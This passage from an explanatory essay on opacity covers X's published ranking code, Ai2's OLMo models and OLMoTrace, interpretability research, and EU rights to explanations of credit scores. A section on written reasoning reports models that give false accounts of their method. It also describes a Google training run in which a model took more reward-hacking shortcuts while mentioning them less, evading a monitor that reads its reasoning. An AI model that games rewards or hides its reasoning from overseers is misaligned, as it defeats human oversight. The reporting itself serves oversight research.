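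The update of 15 May 2026 let outsiders run the search and the ranking. X included a small trained model with two transformer layers, in an archive of about 3 gigabytes, and code for placing advertisements and classifying posts as spam or policy violations. X still left out the ranking weights. The marketing firm Foreground Digital (2026) writes in *X published the real rules of reach* that the May version showed how the system was built, while the August version showed its settings.

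### An audit of the 2025 code

Bekavac and Mayer audited the older repository as it stood after the September 2025 update. They did not analyse the new repository, partly because X's help pages still referred to the old one. Audits of source code are very rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which, a study of news apps, had inspected the code directly.

The repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full. Bekavac and Mayer listed the components that X had described as new or active. They started from the code that assembles the finished timeline and traced each component back to whatever supplies it, until the trace either ended inside the repository or reached something X had not released. They call this method a backwards walk, and they call the places where it leaves the repository dead ends.

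During the walk they also checked each component's reachability, meaning whether the feed's registered code could get to it, because a repository can contain code that nothing uses. Skipping this check leads to false alarms. After the 2023 release, for example, some readers reported that Twitter was demoting tweets about Ukraine. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) traced the code to Spaces, an audio product that played no part in ranking ordinary tweets.

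Bekavac and Mayer sort the components they reach into four tiers:

| Tier | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The factor that lowers the scores of strangers' posts, 0.75 unless X overrides it |
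| III: interface only | A request to an outside service, and the kind of answer it returns | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
| IV: opaque | Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" content, which gets extra ways into the feed |

The reputation formula is 130 + 5.21 × ln(r), rounded and kept between 0 and 100, where r is the account's PageRank. An account's PageRank is higher when it has more followers and when those followers are themselves well followed. If r is one in a million, the score is 58. Anyone can check this calculation, but the ranking model uses the score as one input among many, and the code does not show how much it affects the ranking.

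The fourth tier is opaque because it is hidden from outsiders. X's own staff can presumably open the evergreen table and find out who fills it and how.

To illustrate the tiers, Bekavac and Mayer trace one post, a reply by a paying subscriber, to a user who does not follow the author. The reply comes from one of about 35 sources, and unpublished settings determine which sources run. A published rule requires it to be less than 48 hours old. Outside services then supply the author's subscriber status and, if the feature is on, Grok's labels. Navi, a ranking model that also runs as an outside service, predicts 15 kinds of reaction, and the system adds up the predictions using unpublished weights. By default, the resulting score is multiplied by 0.75 because the post is a reply and by 0.75 again because the user does not follow its author, which leaves 56% of the score. An auditor can therefore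 describe every stage the reply passes through but cannot say whether the user will see it.

### Thirteen dead ends

The audit found 13 dead ends in code that the 2025 feed can reach:

| Missing part | Tier | What an auditor cannot find out |
|---|---|---|
| Navi, the default ranking model | III | How posts get their scores |
| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model | III | Whether and how it ranks posts |
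| The service that matches posts to users' interests | III | How the match affects the ranking |
| Data and settings for the reputation score | II | How reputation affects the ranking |
| Values of the 30 ranking weights | II | Which reactions X rewards |
| On/off switches for Grok, Phoenix and other parts | II | Which components run at all |
| Grok's instructions and the model that produces its labels | III | How a post gets a label |
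| Definitions of Grok's labels | IV | The full set of labels, including political ones |
| Identifiers of Grok's topics | III | Which topic a score refers to |
| The source of the evergreen table | IV | What makes a post evergreen |
| The contents of the evergreen video index | III | Which videos the feed can retrieve regardless of age |
| The source of the gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | IV | How accounts get them |
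| The product behind the feed's video carousel | IV | How it selects and ranks videos |

Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the components that decide which posts appear, and in what order, belong to the two least inspectable tiers. This is true of the models and the labels, but their own classification puts the ranking weights in the second tier, and the sunset example shows that the weights can reverse the order of posts. The distinction matters for remedies because X could publish the 30 weights with almost no effort, whereas releasing the models raises questions of privacy and competition.

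The unused code contained another 36 references to settings that the release does not define. X had left three old pipelines from 2023 in the repository that the rebuilt feed no longer used. The 36 settings include the 17 ranking weights of the 2023 model, filters against "competitor" accounts, and a rule that gave verified authors easier access to strangers' feeds. The July 2023 version still defined all of them. Without the reachability check, Bekavac and Mayer would have reported them as further gaps in the current system.

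The explicit multipliers that increased paying subscribers' reach are gone from the 2025 code or sit in parts that no longer run. But subscriber status is still an input to the ranking model, which may have learned to raise or lower scores based on it. Readers of the 2023 code could see the advantage as a number, but by 2025 measuring any advantage would have required testing the model. Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring pairs of posts that are identical except for the author's status, which is how the journalists tested for gender in Rotterdam's model.

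The audit also found a label for the political leaning of posts. According to a comment in the code, the label is used only for statistics and does not affect recommendations, and the released code is consistent with this. However, the code can record how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts each user was shown. This logging is off by default, and the release does not show whether X has turned it on or what other systems do with the counts. All of the audit's findings describe the published code, not what the live feed does.

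### What the August 2026 release added

On 13 August 2026, X published the ranking weights in the new repository, along with model settings and the rules for whether a post is visible. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes TechCrunch, reports that the repository became 10 to 15 times larger. Foreground Digital lists the weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −31.2 for blocking the author, −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report.

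These values determine the order of the two invented posts. The sunset scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 on likes and replies alone, and the provocative remark scores 0.175. Subtracting 234 × 0.0002 = 0.047 for predicted reports lowers the remark's score to 0.128 and puts the sunset first. A report probability of just over 1 in 10,000 is enough to switch the order.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights apply to the model's predictions for one viewer, not to the reactions a post has already received. Many users missed this when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to a comment in the code, the weights also account for how often people take each action, so rare actions need larger weights to have any effect.

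X's visibility rules apply 26 fewer checks to a post when the viewer follows its author, so the system can drop a post from strangers' feeds and still show it to followers. One rule removes certain posts from recommendations because of Brazil's 2026 elections, and the code quotes the relevant law above it. A post's author could read such a rule and dispute it, as a borrower could dispute a weight in the lender's scorecard.

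X also introduced Under the Hood, a tool for users who suspect that X has quietly limited their reach (shadowbanning). Anyone who has posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing which labels X applied to their account or posts during the last calendar month. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) criticises the file for containing mostly aggregate statistics in a raw format that few users will want to open. Washenko's *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (2026) reports that X extended the tool in September to cases where local laws had reduced a post's visibility.

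In August, X supplied the weights that had been missing for the new system and much of the missing information about visibility. To reproduce an actual feed, an outsider still needs the exact model X was running, the user's history and the candidates available at that moment. X cannot publish users' histories without exposing what they read and liked. X also keeps updating the weights, so the published ones go out of date.

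### Does X run the code it publishes?

X defended the August release by saying that people should be able to judge for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach" and whether the system is fair (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). Keith Coleman, the company's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run some of the systems and suggest improvements to the code. Musk had gone further in 2023, promising that anyone interested would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see.

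Critics answer that nobody outside X can confirm that the published code is the code that runs. Several Slashdot readers raised this objection in August, and one expected the general code to be genuine but not the "levers" that staff can pull on the live system. Another thought more openness was worthwhile anyway. Messing saw no sign that the 2023 release was inauthentic, but genuine code can still be incomplete or out of date. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, yet after its first release the old repository received only two substantial updates, one in July 2023 and one in September 2025.

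Outsiders can sometimes show that a release doesn't match the code X runs. If a published rule removes every post older than 48 hours and users keep finding week-old posts in that part of the feed, X must be running some other code. A feed that obeys all the published rules is much weaker evidence that the release is accurate, because a hidden adjustment could reorder posts without breaking any of them. Proving a match would require access to X's servers. An auditor there could compare digests of the running files with digests of the published ones. The auditor could also rerun a random sample of real requests through the published code, using the inputs and model versions that X had logged, and check whether it produces the same feeds.

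Grok's labels complicate such a replay, because a language model may label the same post differently the second time. Bekavac and Mayer therefore argue that even publishing Grok's instructions and parameters would not make its labels reproducible. This is too strong if X fixes the model's random choices and its computing set-up, but an auditor can more easily use a record of the labels, which the 2025 code stores after Grok produces them. That record is enough to trace what the feed did with the labels, but it does not explain why Grok labelled a post as spam.

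### What publication would not reveal

If X published everything and proved that it was running the same files, readers could see from the ranking weights that reports count heavily, but not why the model predicts a report probability of 0.0002 for one post and zero for another. As with the lender's network, the training code contains no criteria. Narayanan adds that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms generally behave more alike than two trained with the same algorithm on different data, so the training code is a poor guide to what the feed promotes.

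X also made this problem worse when it removed its hand-engineered features. People can criticise the formula for an author's reputation, but a transformer that learns from sequences of likes and replies may rely on patterns that nobody has named. X's engineers can run experiments that outsiders can't, but they don't have a list of these patterns either, and research into what transformers have learned has not yet produced one for a feed.

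People can still measure what such a model does. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study's finding that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. Bekavac and Mayer also cite a randomised experiment in which ranking by predicted engagement amplified emotional posts that were hostile to other groups. This can happen without anyone writing a rule that favours outrage. If angry people reply more, a model trained to predict replies will give high scores to posts that make them angry, and a large weight on replies will push those posts up. X can lower that weight once someone notices this effect, or any other that shows up in tests.

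### What EU law requires

X published its code voluntarily. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes separate duties, which are strictest for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. The largest must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce the risks that their systems create for elections, public health and fundamental rights. Regulators can demand an explanation of a system's design and logic, and approved researchers can request data that is not public. The Act does not mention source code, but it does not rule out requests for it.

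Bekavac and Mayer intend their list of dead ends to guide these requests. They recommend asking for the values used in production, Grok's instructions and its accuracy for each label, and a list of the code that the feed uses. They also want X to keep the published code up to date with the live system. Regulators and researchers with these powers could obtain the withheld parts and the live system's logs, which X's critics cannot get from a public repository.

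In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act for the deceptive design of its paid checkmark, faults in its advertising repository, and its failure to give researchers proper access to data. None of the three breaches concerned how X ranks posts. The Commission has since opened a separate investigation into the risks of Grok's use in the EU.

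## A language model with a complete public record

X's critics could not obtain the exact model that ranked their feeds, the data behind it or its logs. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes all of these for its OLMo language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training works much as it did for the invented lender's network, with huge amounts of text in place of past loans. Anyone can download what went into an OLMo model, so secrecy can explain very little of what people still do not know about it.

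### What Ai2 has released

The latest release, Olmicro, came out on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters at one point in training, and Ai2 saved most of these every 1,000 steps. Researchers can use them to see when an ability first appears, or restart training from any of them.

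Ai2's larger Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters, date from November 2025. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list what the institute released with them:

| Part of the trace | What anyone can download |
|---|---|
| Text available for training | 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text for the first stage, 2 trillion for the second and 640 billion for the third |
| Text the models trained on | The exact selection for each stage: up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion, then 50 or 100 billion |
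| Later training in answering and reasoning | Example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and the problems used in reinforcement learning |
| Programs | Code for cleaning the data, removing duplicates, training and evaluation |
| The model over time | Intermediate checkpoints and the finished model from each stage |
| The training runs | Logs for the main models |

Repeating the whole process would be expensive. The first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or nearly 1.4 million processor-hours. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. The first and longest training stage of the smallest Olmicro model took eight processors about a day, or 192 processor-hours, so a university department could afford to check that stage.

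An auditor would also need to know about decisions that Ai2's staff made during training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they ran the second stage twice in parallel, merged the results, and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoint. They also ran each part of the later training several times with different settings. Someone with only the code and data could follow every instruction correctly and still produce a different model.

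### How OLMoTrace matches an output to training text

Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data" in its announcement, *Olmo 3*. Its main tool for this is OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (*OLMoTrace*, 2025) built for the previous generation of models. The largest of those was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens from 3.2 billion documents.

OLMoTrace first finds every passage of a model's output that also occurs word for word in the training data, then drops any passage that is part of a longer match. A passage may not begin or end in the middle of a word or continue past a full stop. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of an output about the singer Celine Dion. One match is "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began", so the tool does not list "Quebec, Canada" separately.

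Reading through trillions of tokens for each answer would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues prepare an index called a suffix array. It is a sorted list of every position in the training data, ordered by the text that starts there. If the training data were just "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list would be:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
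6. the mat

Suppose the model writes "the cat slept". In alphabetical order, this belongs between entries 5 and 6. It shares two words with entry 5 and one with entry 6, and no other entry can share more, so the longest match is "the cat". The tool finds this place by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. It then repeats the search from each later position in the output.

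OLMoTrace next drops matches that are too ordinary to be interesting. It multiplies the frequencies of a passage's tokens in the training data and keeps the passages with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It keeps one passage for every 20 tokens of output, which comes to 23 passages for an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in a test by Liu and colleagues. For each passage it then fetches up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more. Finally, it merges overlapping passages and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the conversation. In the test, finding the passages and fetching the documents took 4.5 seconds on average.

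In one published example, an OLMo model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlighted the sentence and listed ten training documents that contained it. The user could open one, read the surrounding text and find the address of the original web page. This helps the user check the fact, because they can see whether the source is an encyclopaedia or a careless blog.

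### Why a match does not show a cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that the documents caused the output, or even that they support it. A document caused the sentence about the Space Needle only if the model would have written something else without it. Suppose 1,000 web pages give the same date. Deleting any one of them probably wouldn't change the output, although deleting all of them might. OLMoTrace displays ten of the 1,000 at random, and the user cannot tell whether any of those ten affected the output.

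The direct way to test whether documents influenced an output is to delete them and train the model again, which could cost millions of dollars to test a single sentence. Influence functions require less computation, using gradients from training to estimate how an output would change if one document were missing. Liu and colleagues consider even this too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens. They search for shared wording instead because they expect similar text to be influential. This is a reasonable guess, but it does not replace the direct test.

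The tool can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests it on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that occur in many programs. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. An answer with no matches may therefore still be a close paraphrase of one document.

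In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model solved a competition mathematics problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things out of 10, which is 10! / (4! × 6!) = 210. OLMoTrace found this calculation, word for word, in the data from the later training. Even an exact match like this doesn't show whether the model memorised the line or learned to do such calculations, in which case it would write the same line because the line is correct. To find out, a researcher could try numbers that never occur in the training data, or look at what happens inside the model.

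### Circuit tracing

Olmo 3's largest model has 32 billion parameters, compared with 100,601 in the lender's network, and none of them is labelled with what it does. Companies that make closed models have the same problem. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the index of the company's interpretability papers, begins by saying of language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

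Researchers had found that many neurons, also called hidden units, responded to apparently unrelated things, which made it hard to interpret a network by examining its neurons individually. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts across the same neurons. In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for getting round this problem, in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

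The researchers first train a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the layers of neurons in the original. It has many more units, called features, than the original has neurons (30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku), but a penalty in training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given token. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to stand for something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6".

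nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, a forum post that applies a similar approach to the small open model GPT-2, gives the formula for how strongly such a feature is active:

activation = max(0, x · e + c)

Here x is the list of numbers the model has built up for a token, e is the feature's own list of the same length, and c is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, as in X's search for posts. With invented values of e = (1, −0.5) and c = −0.2, a token with x = (0.8, 0.3) gives 0.8 − 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.45, so the feature is active. A token with x = (0.1, 0.9) gives −0.55, which the formula turns into zero, so the feature is inactive.

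The researchers then draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Its points are the active features, the words of the prompt and the possible next words, and each arrow shows how much one point adds to another. If the feature above has a connection of strength 2 to a later feature, it adds 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 to that feature. Anthropic's graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" leads from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from these and features for capitals to "Austin". The researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features with those for California in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento".

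Changing a suspected cause and observing the effect provides evidence that OLMoTrace cannot supply. The intervention also gives a reason that a person can understand, though only for one prompt.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Anthropic's best-known example is the sum 36 + 59. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one group of features estimates the size of the answer from "about 36" and "about 60", while another works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. The model combines the two results to get 95. If the rough estimate allows anything from 88 to 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

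When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This is a correct way to add, but nothing like it appears in the graph, so the explanation is a false account of how the model got the answer. The model presumably learned to add by being trained to predict correct sums, and learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it.

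Anthropic reported serious limits. The graphs gave the researchers a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and reading one could take hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words. In tests on a smaller model, the replacement model's most likely next word matched the original's only about half the time, so for each prompt the researchers had to add correction terms that nobody can interpret. The method also does not explain the model's attention, the part that determines which earlier words it draws on. nuppal has tried to extend the replacement to attention, but in GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. A graph of the replacement model may not describe the original accurately, which is why interventions like the one with California are important.

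### Are the neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, an early image network that had supplied much of the evidence for superposition. Its most famous neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

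Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design and says weak tools made them look worse. In a network with the same size and training data but later design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. This is good evidence that at least some opacity comes from design choices that engineers can change, though it concerns an image network. For one language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

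Anthropic published related findings in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, point out that earlier work mostly focused on what makes a neuron fire, and instead examine what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in the open model Llama 3.1 fires both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", a connection that is hard to see without knowing the tool's name. An automatic description based on what makes the neuron fire did not mention the name.

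Shone and Dunlap took up the three main objections to studying neurons:

| Objection | What they found |
|---|---|
| One neuron mixes unrelated concepts | It contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |
| The meaning of a neuron's output changes from layer to layer | It stays roughly the same across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | They are, but the neurons involved generally stand for concepts related to the fact |

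They tested this by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also traces circuits directly through neurons, and finds that explaining an output requires no more neurons than it would learned features. If this holds up, researchers could do without a replacement model, and would no longer have to worry that the graph describes the replacement rather than the original model.

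### Doubts about readable neurons

Stanford computer scientist Chris Potts told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Cammarata does call it a "working hypothesis". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study Goodfire has since published, tests whether short descriptions of neurons can predict when they will fire. This answers part of the criticism, because a description that predicts new cases does more than explain past ones. The study also includes a comparison with random directions, which is important because people can find plausible labels for almost any pattern, and the usual summary scores often don't distinguish learned features from artefacts of the input.

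Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. This is compatible with Cammarata's argument, which is mainly about how hard the rest will be to read. But it means that having a promising method for understanding today's models is not a reason to treat them as already understood.

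The number of neurons is a harder problem to overcome. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token, about 8%, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, including some from the OLMo family. Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number per token rose about twentyfold.

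In a model with 40 layers, 320 neurons per layer would come to 12,800 for each token, or 5.9 million for an answer of 458 tokens. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a person could not read the list and say why the model gave the answer. To turn the labels into a statement of criteria, someone would still have to work out which neurons mattered together and express that briefly. Cammarata expects AI agents to run such experiments on a large scale. This is plausible, but a manager or judge would then depend on another model's summary and need some way to check it.

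Anthropic's interpretability team has become less focused on complete understanding. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly at breaking models down into interpretable parts, and now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. This work includes finding out why a model misbehaved and catching problems that the model's written output does not reveal. An investigator can sometimes answer such narrow questions without knowing all the criteria.

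The evidence makes permanent opacity look less likely than it did in 2025, but it does not suggest that opacity has already gone. Most organisations could not use these methods, which require access to the model's internal numbers.

### Why a model's written reasoning is not a trace

Many recent models, including Olmo 3 Think, write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its decision, because a model can describe its method fluently and still be wrong, as in the earlier example of adding 36 and 59. Ai2 to some extent encourages people to treat the text as such a record when it advertises that users can inspect the reasoning and trace it back to the data and training decisions behind it. But the training data for Olmo 3 Think include artificial examples of long reasoning, so a match between the model's reasoning and this data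 may only show where the model picked up a phrase.

Training can make this worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way to earn the reward without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The figures come from the company's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage, which concerns a small run that was not part of any product:

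| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Shortcuts it took without mentioning them | 11.2% | 36.4% |

A supervisor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by 61%, when, judging by the solutions, it had risen by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

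Reading the written reasoning would still have caught many of the model's shortcuts, since it mentioned almost two-thirds of them even at the end of the run. An admitted shortcut is worth following up, but the lack of an admission proves little. Similarly, a language model's written claim that it ignored a loan applicant's address would prove little about whether the address affected the refusal.

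Two further developments weaken the written record. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning when instructed to. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at this, but nobody knew when the model was released because the test did not yet exist.

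### The closed models that most organisations use

An organisation that uses OLMo can at least look up the model's training data. Most organisations use models from companies that disclose far less. Even companies that let people download a model's parameters usually withhold the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

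The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most thorough comparison of companies. A foundation model is a large model that others adapt for many purposes. In the index, "transparency" means public disclosure, which is broader than traceability, and a company is "opaque" if it withholds information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information themselves for six that did not. They also let companies respond and improve their disclosures.

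| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall in 2025 partly reflects a harder test. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which shared the lowest score of 14 with the image company Midjourney. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it had used to train its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6.

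IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. Wan and colleagues note that the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy, but three companies are too few to be sure. The best-known developers, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, are in the middle, with an average score of 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that the large American companies in this group want to avoid a bad ranking but see little to gain from a very good one.

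Publishing parameters did not guarantee a good score either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download their main models but average only 30 points. A hospital or bank that downloads one of these models can run experiments on its neurons, but it cannot search the training data as OLMoTrace does. With a fully closed model it can do neither. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders do not know whether Goodfire's methods would work on the companies' unpublished designs, so secrecy also slows research into opacity.

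The index found the least disclosure about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Companies publish many test results, but none adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests. A buyer therefore can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers. With Olmo 3, a buyer can search the training data for the test questions and inspect the program that Ai2 used to remove them.

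## Credit scores and the duty to explain them

When a model refuses someone credit in the European Union or the United States, the law often entitles them to an explanation. The American duty to explain dates from the 1970s, when a typical score was a short list of points. Both legal systems now apply their duties to models whose makers cannot read the criteria, and it is unclear whether any explanation of such a model can meet those duties.

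### How a credit agency's score became a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or explicitly agreed to by the person. Article 15(1)(h) lets people who are subject to these automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

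Credit agencies seemed to fall outside these provisions, because an agency only calculates a score and a bank then decides. The agency could tell a refused customer that it had made no decision, and the bank could say that it did not know how the score was calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. As Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, producing a score automatically is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The agency, which knows how it calculated the score, then has to explain it.

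Whether a bank's use of a score meets the test can be disputed on the facts. A bank that treats the score as one consideration among many may not be drawing strongly on it, and the customer can hardly tell how much weight the score had.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The next case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically assessed her creditworthiness as insufficient. The judgment describes how long it took her to get even a legal answer about the reason.

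Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain its logic to CK. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her. It had given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data were weighted equally in it. In October 2019 a federal court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the score had been produced. The company disclosed nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied, so CK went back to court.

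The Vienna court that heard this second case noticed that, according to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment used to refuse her the contract had rated her a bad risk for €10 a month. This was worse than a thin explanation, because the company had apparently described a different calculation from the one behind the refusal.

The court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the company should disclose:

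- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the rest. Such a list is a strong check on a simple formula. Suppose the invented lender disclosed three cases: an income of 30,000 with one missed payment and a probability of 0.475, the same income with no missed payments and 0.80, and an income of 40,000 with no missed payments and 0.90. The corresponding values of z are about −0.1, 1.4 and 2.2. The first two cases differ only by a missed payment, so its weight is −1.5. The last two differ only by 10,000 of income, so its weight is 0.8, and the constant must be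 −1.0. Three cases are enough to recover the whole scorecard, which helps verification but also shows why a company might call the list a trade secret. The same method would not recover the network's 100,601 parameters.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result in their case. It reasoned that the information is meant to help people use their Article 22 rights to give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

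The judges also compared the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful", the Romanian to "relevant" and the Spanish to "significant", while the English and German words can also mean "easy to understand". The court decided that these meanings complement each other, so the information has to be both relevant and intelligible.

The company must therefore describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Simply handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or describing every step of the process in detail, would not be concise or intelligible enough. The court calls this duty a requirement of transparency, by which it means intelligibility to the person affected. Transparency in the sense of traceability, such as a record of every step, would not meet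 the requirement.

This is the right result for the refused applicant and the lender's network, since a step-by-step account of the calculation would give her nothing to contest. The case for withholding a short formula is weaker. The lender's scorecard is easy to put into words ("each missed payment lowers your score as much as losing 18,750 of income would"), but the numbers are better evidence for an applicant who has some help. The judgment does not forbid a company to disclose its formula, but doing so does not fulfil the duty to explain.

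The court added that a company must explain its processing even when it is complicated. It did not say what should happen if nobody can state the principles that a model applies, and CK's case did not require an answer. In the list, the expert assumed a formula with factors, values and intervals, much like a scorecard. The company's own staff could presumably read such a formula, so CK's problem was the company's secrecy. A lender with an opaque model could read the judgment as permission to give whatever true and useful information it can produce, or as a ban on using a model that it cannot explain. The first reading fits better with the court's suggestion that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which a lender can do without knowing the model's criteria.

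### Trade secrets go to the judge

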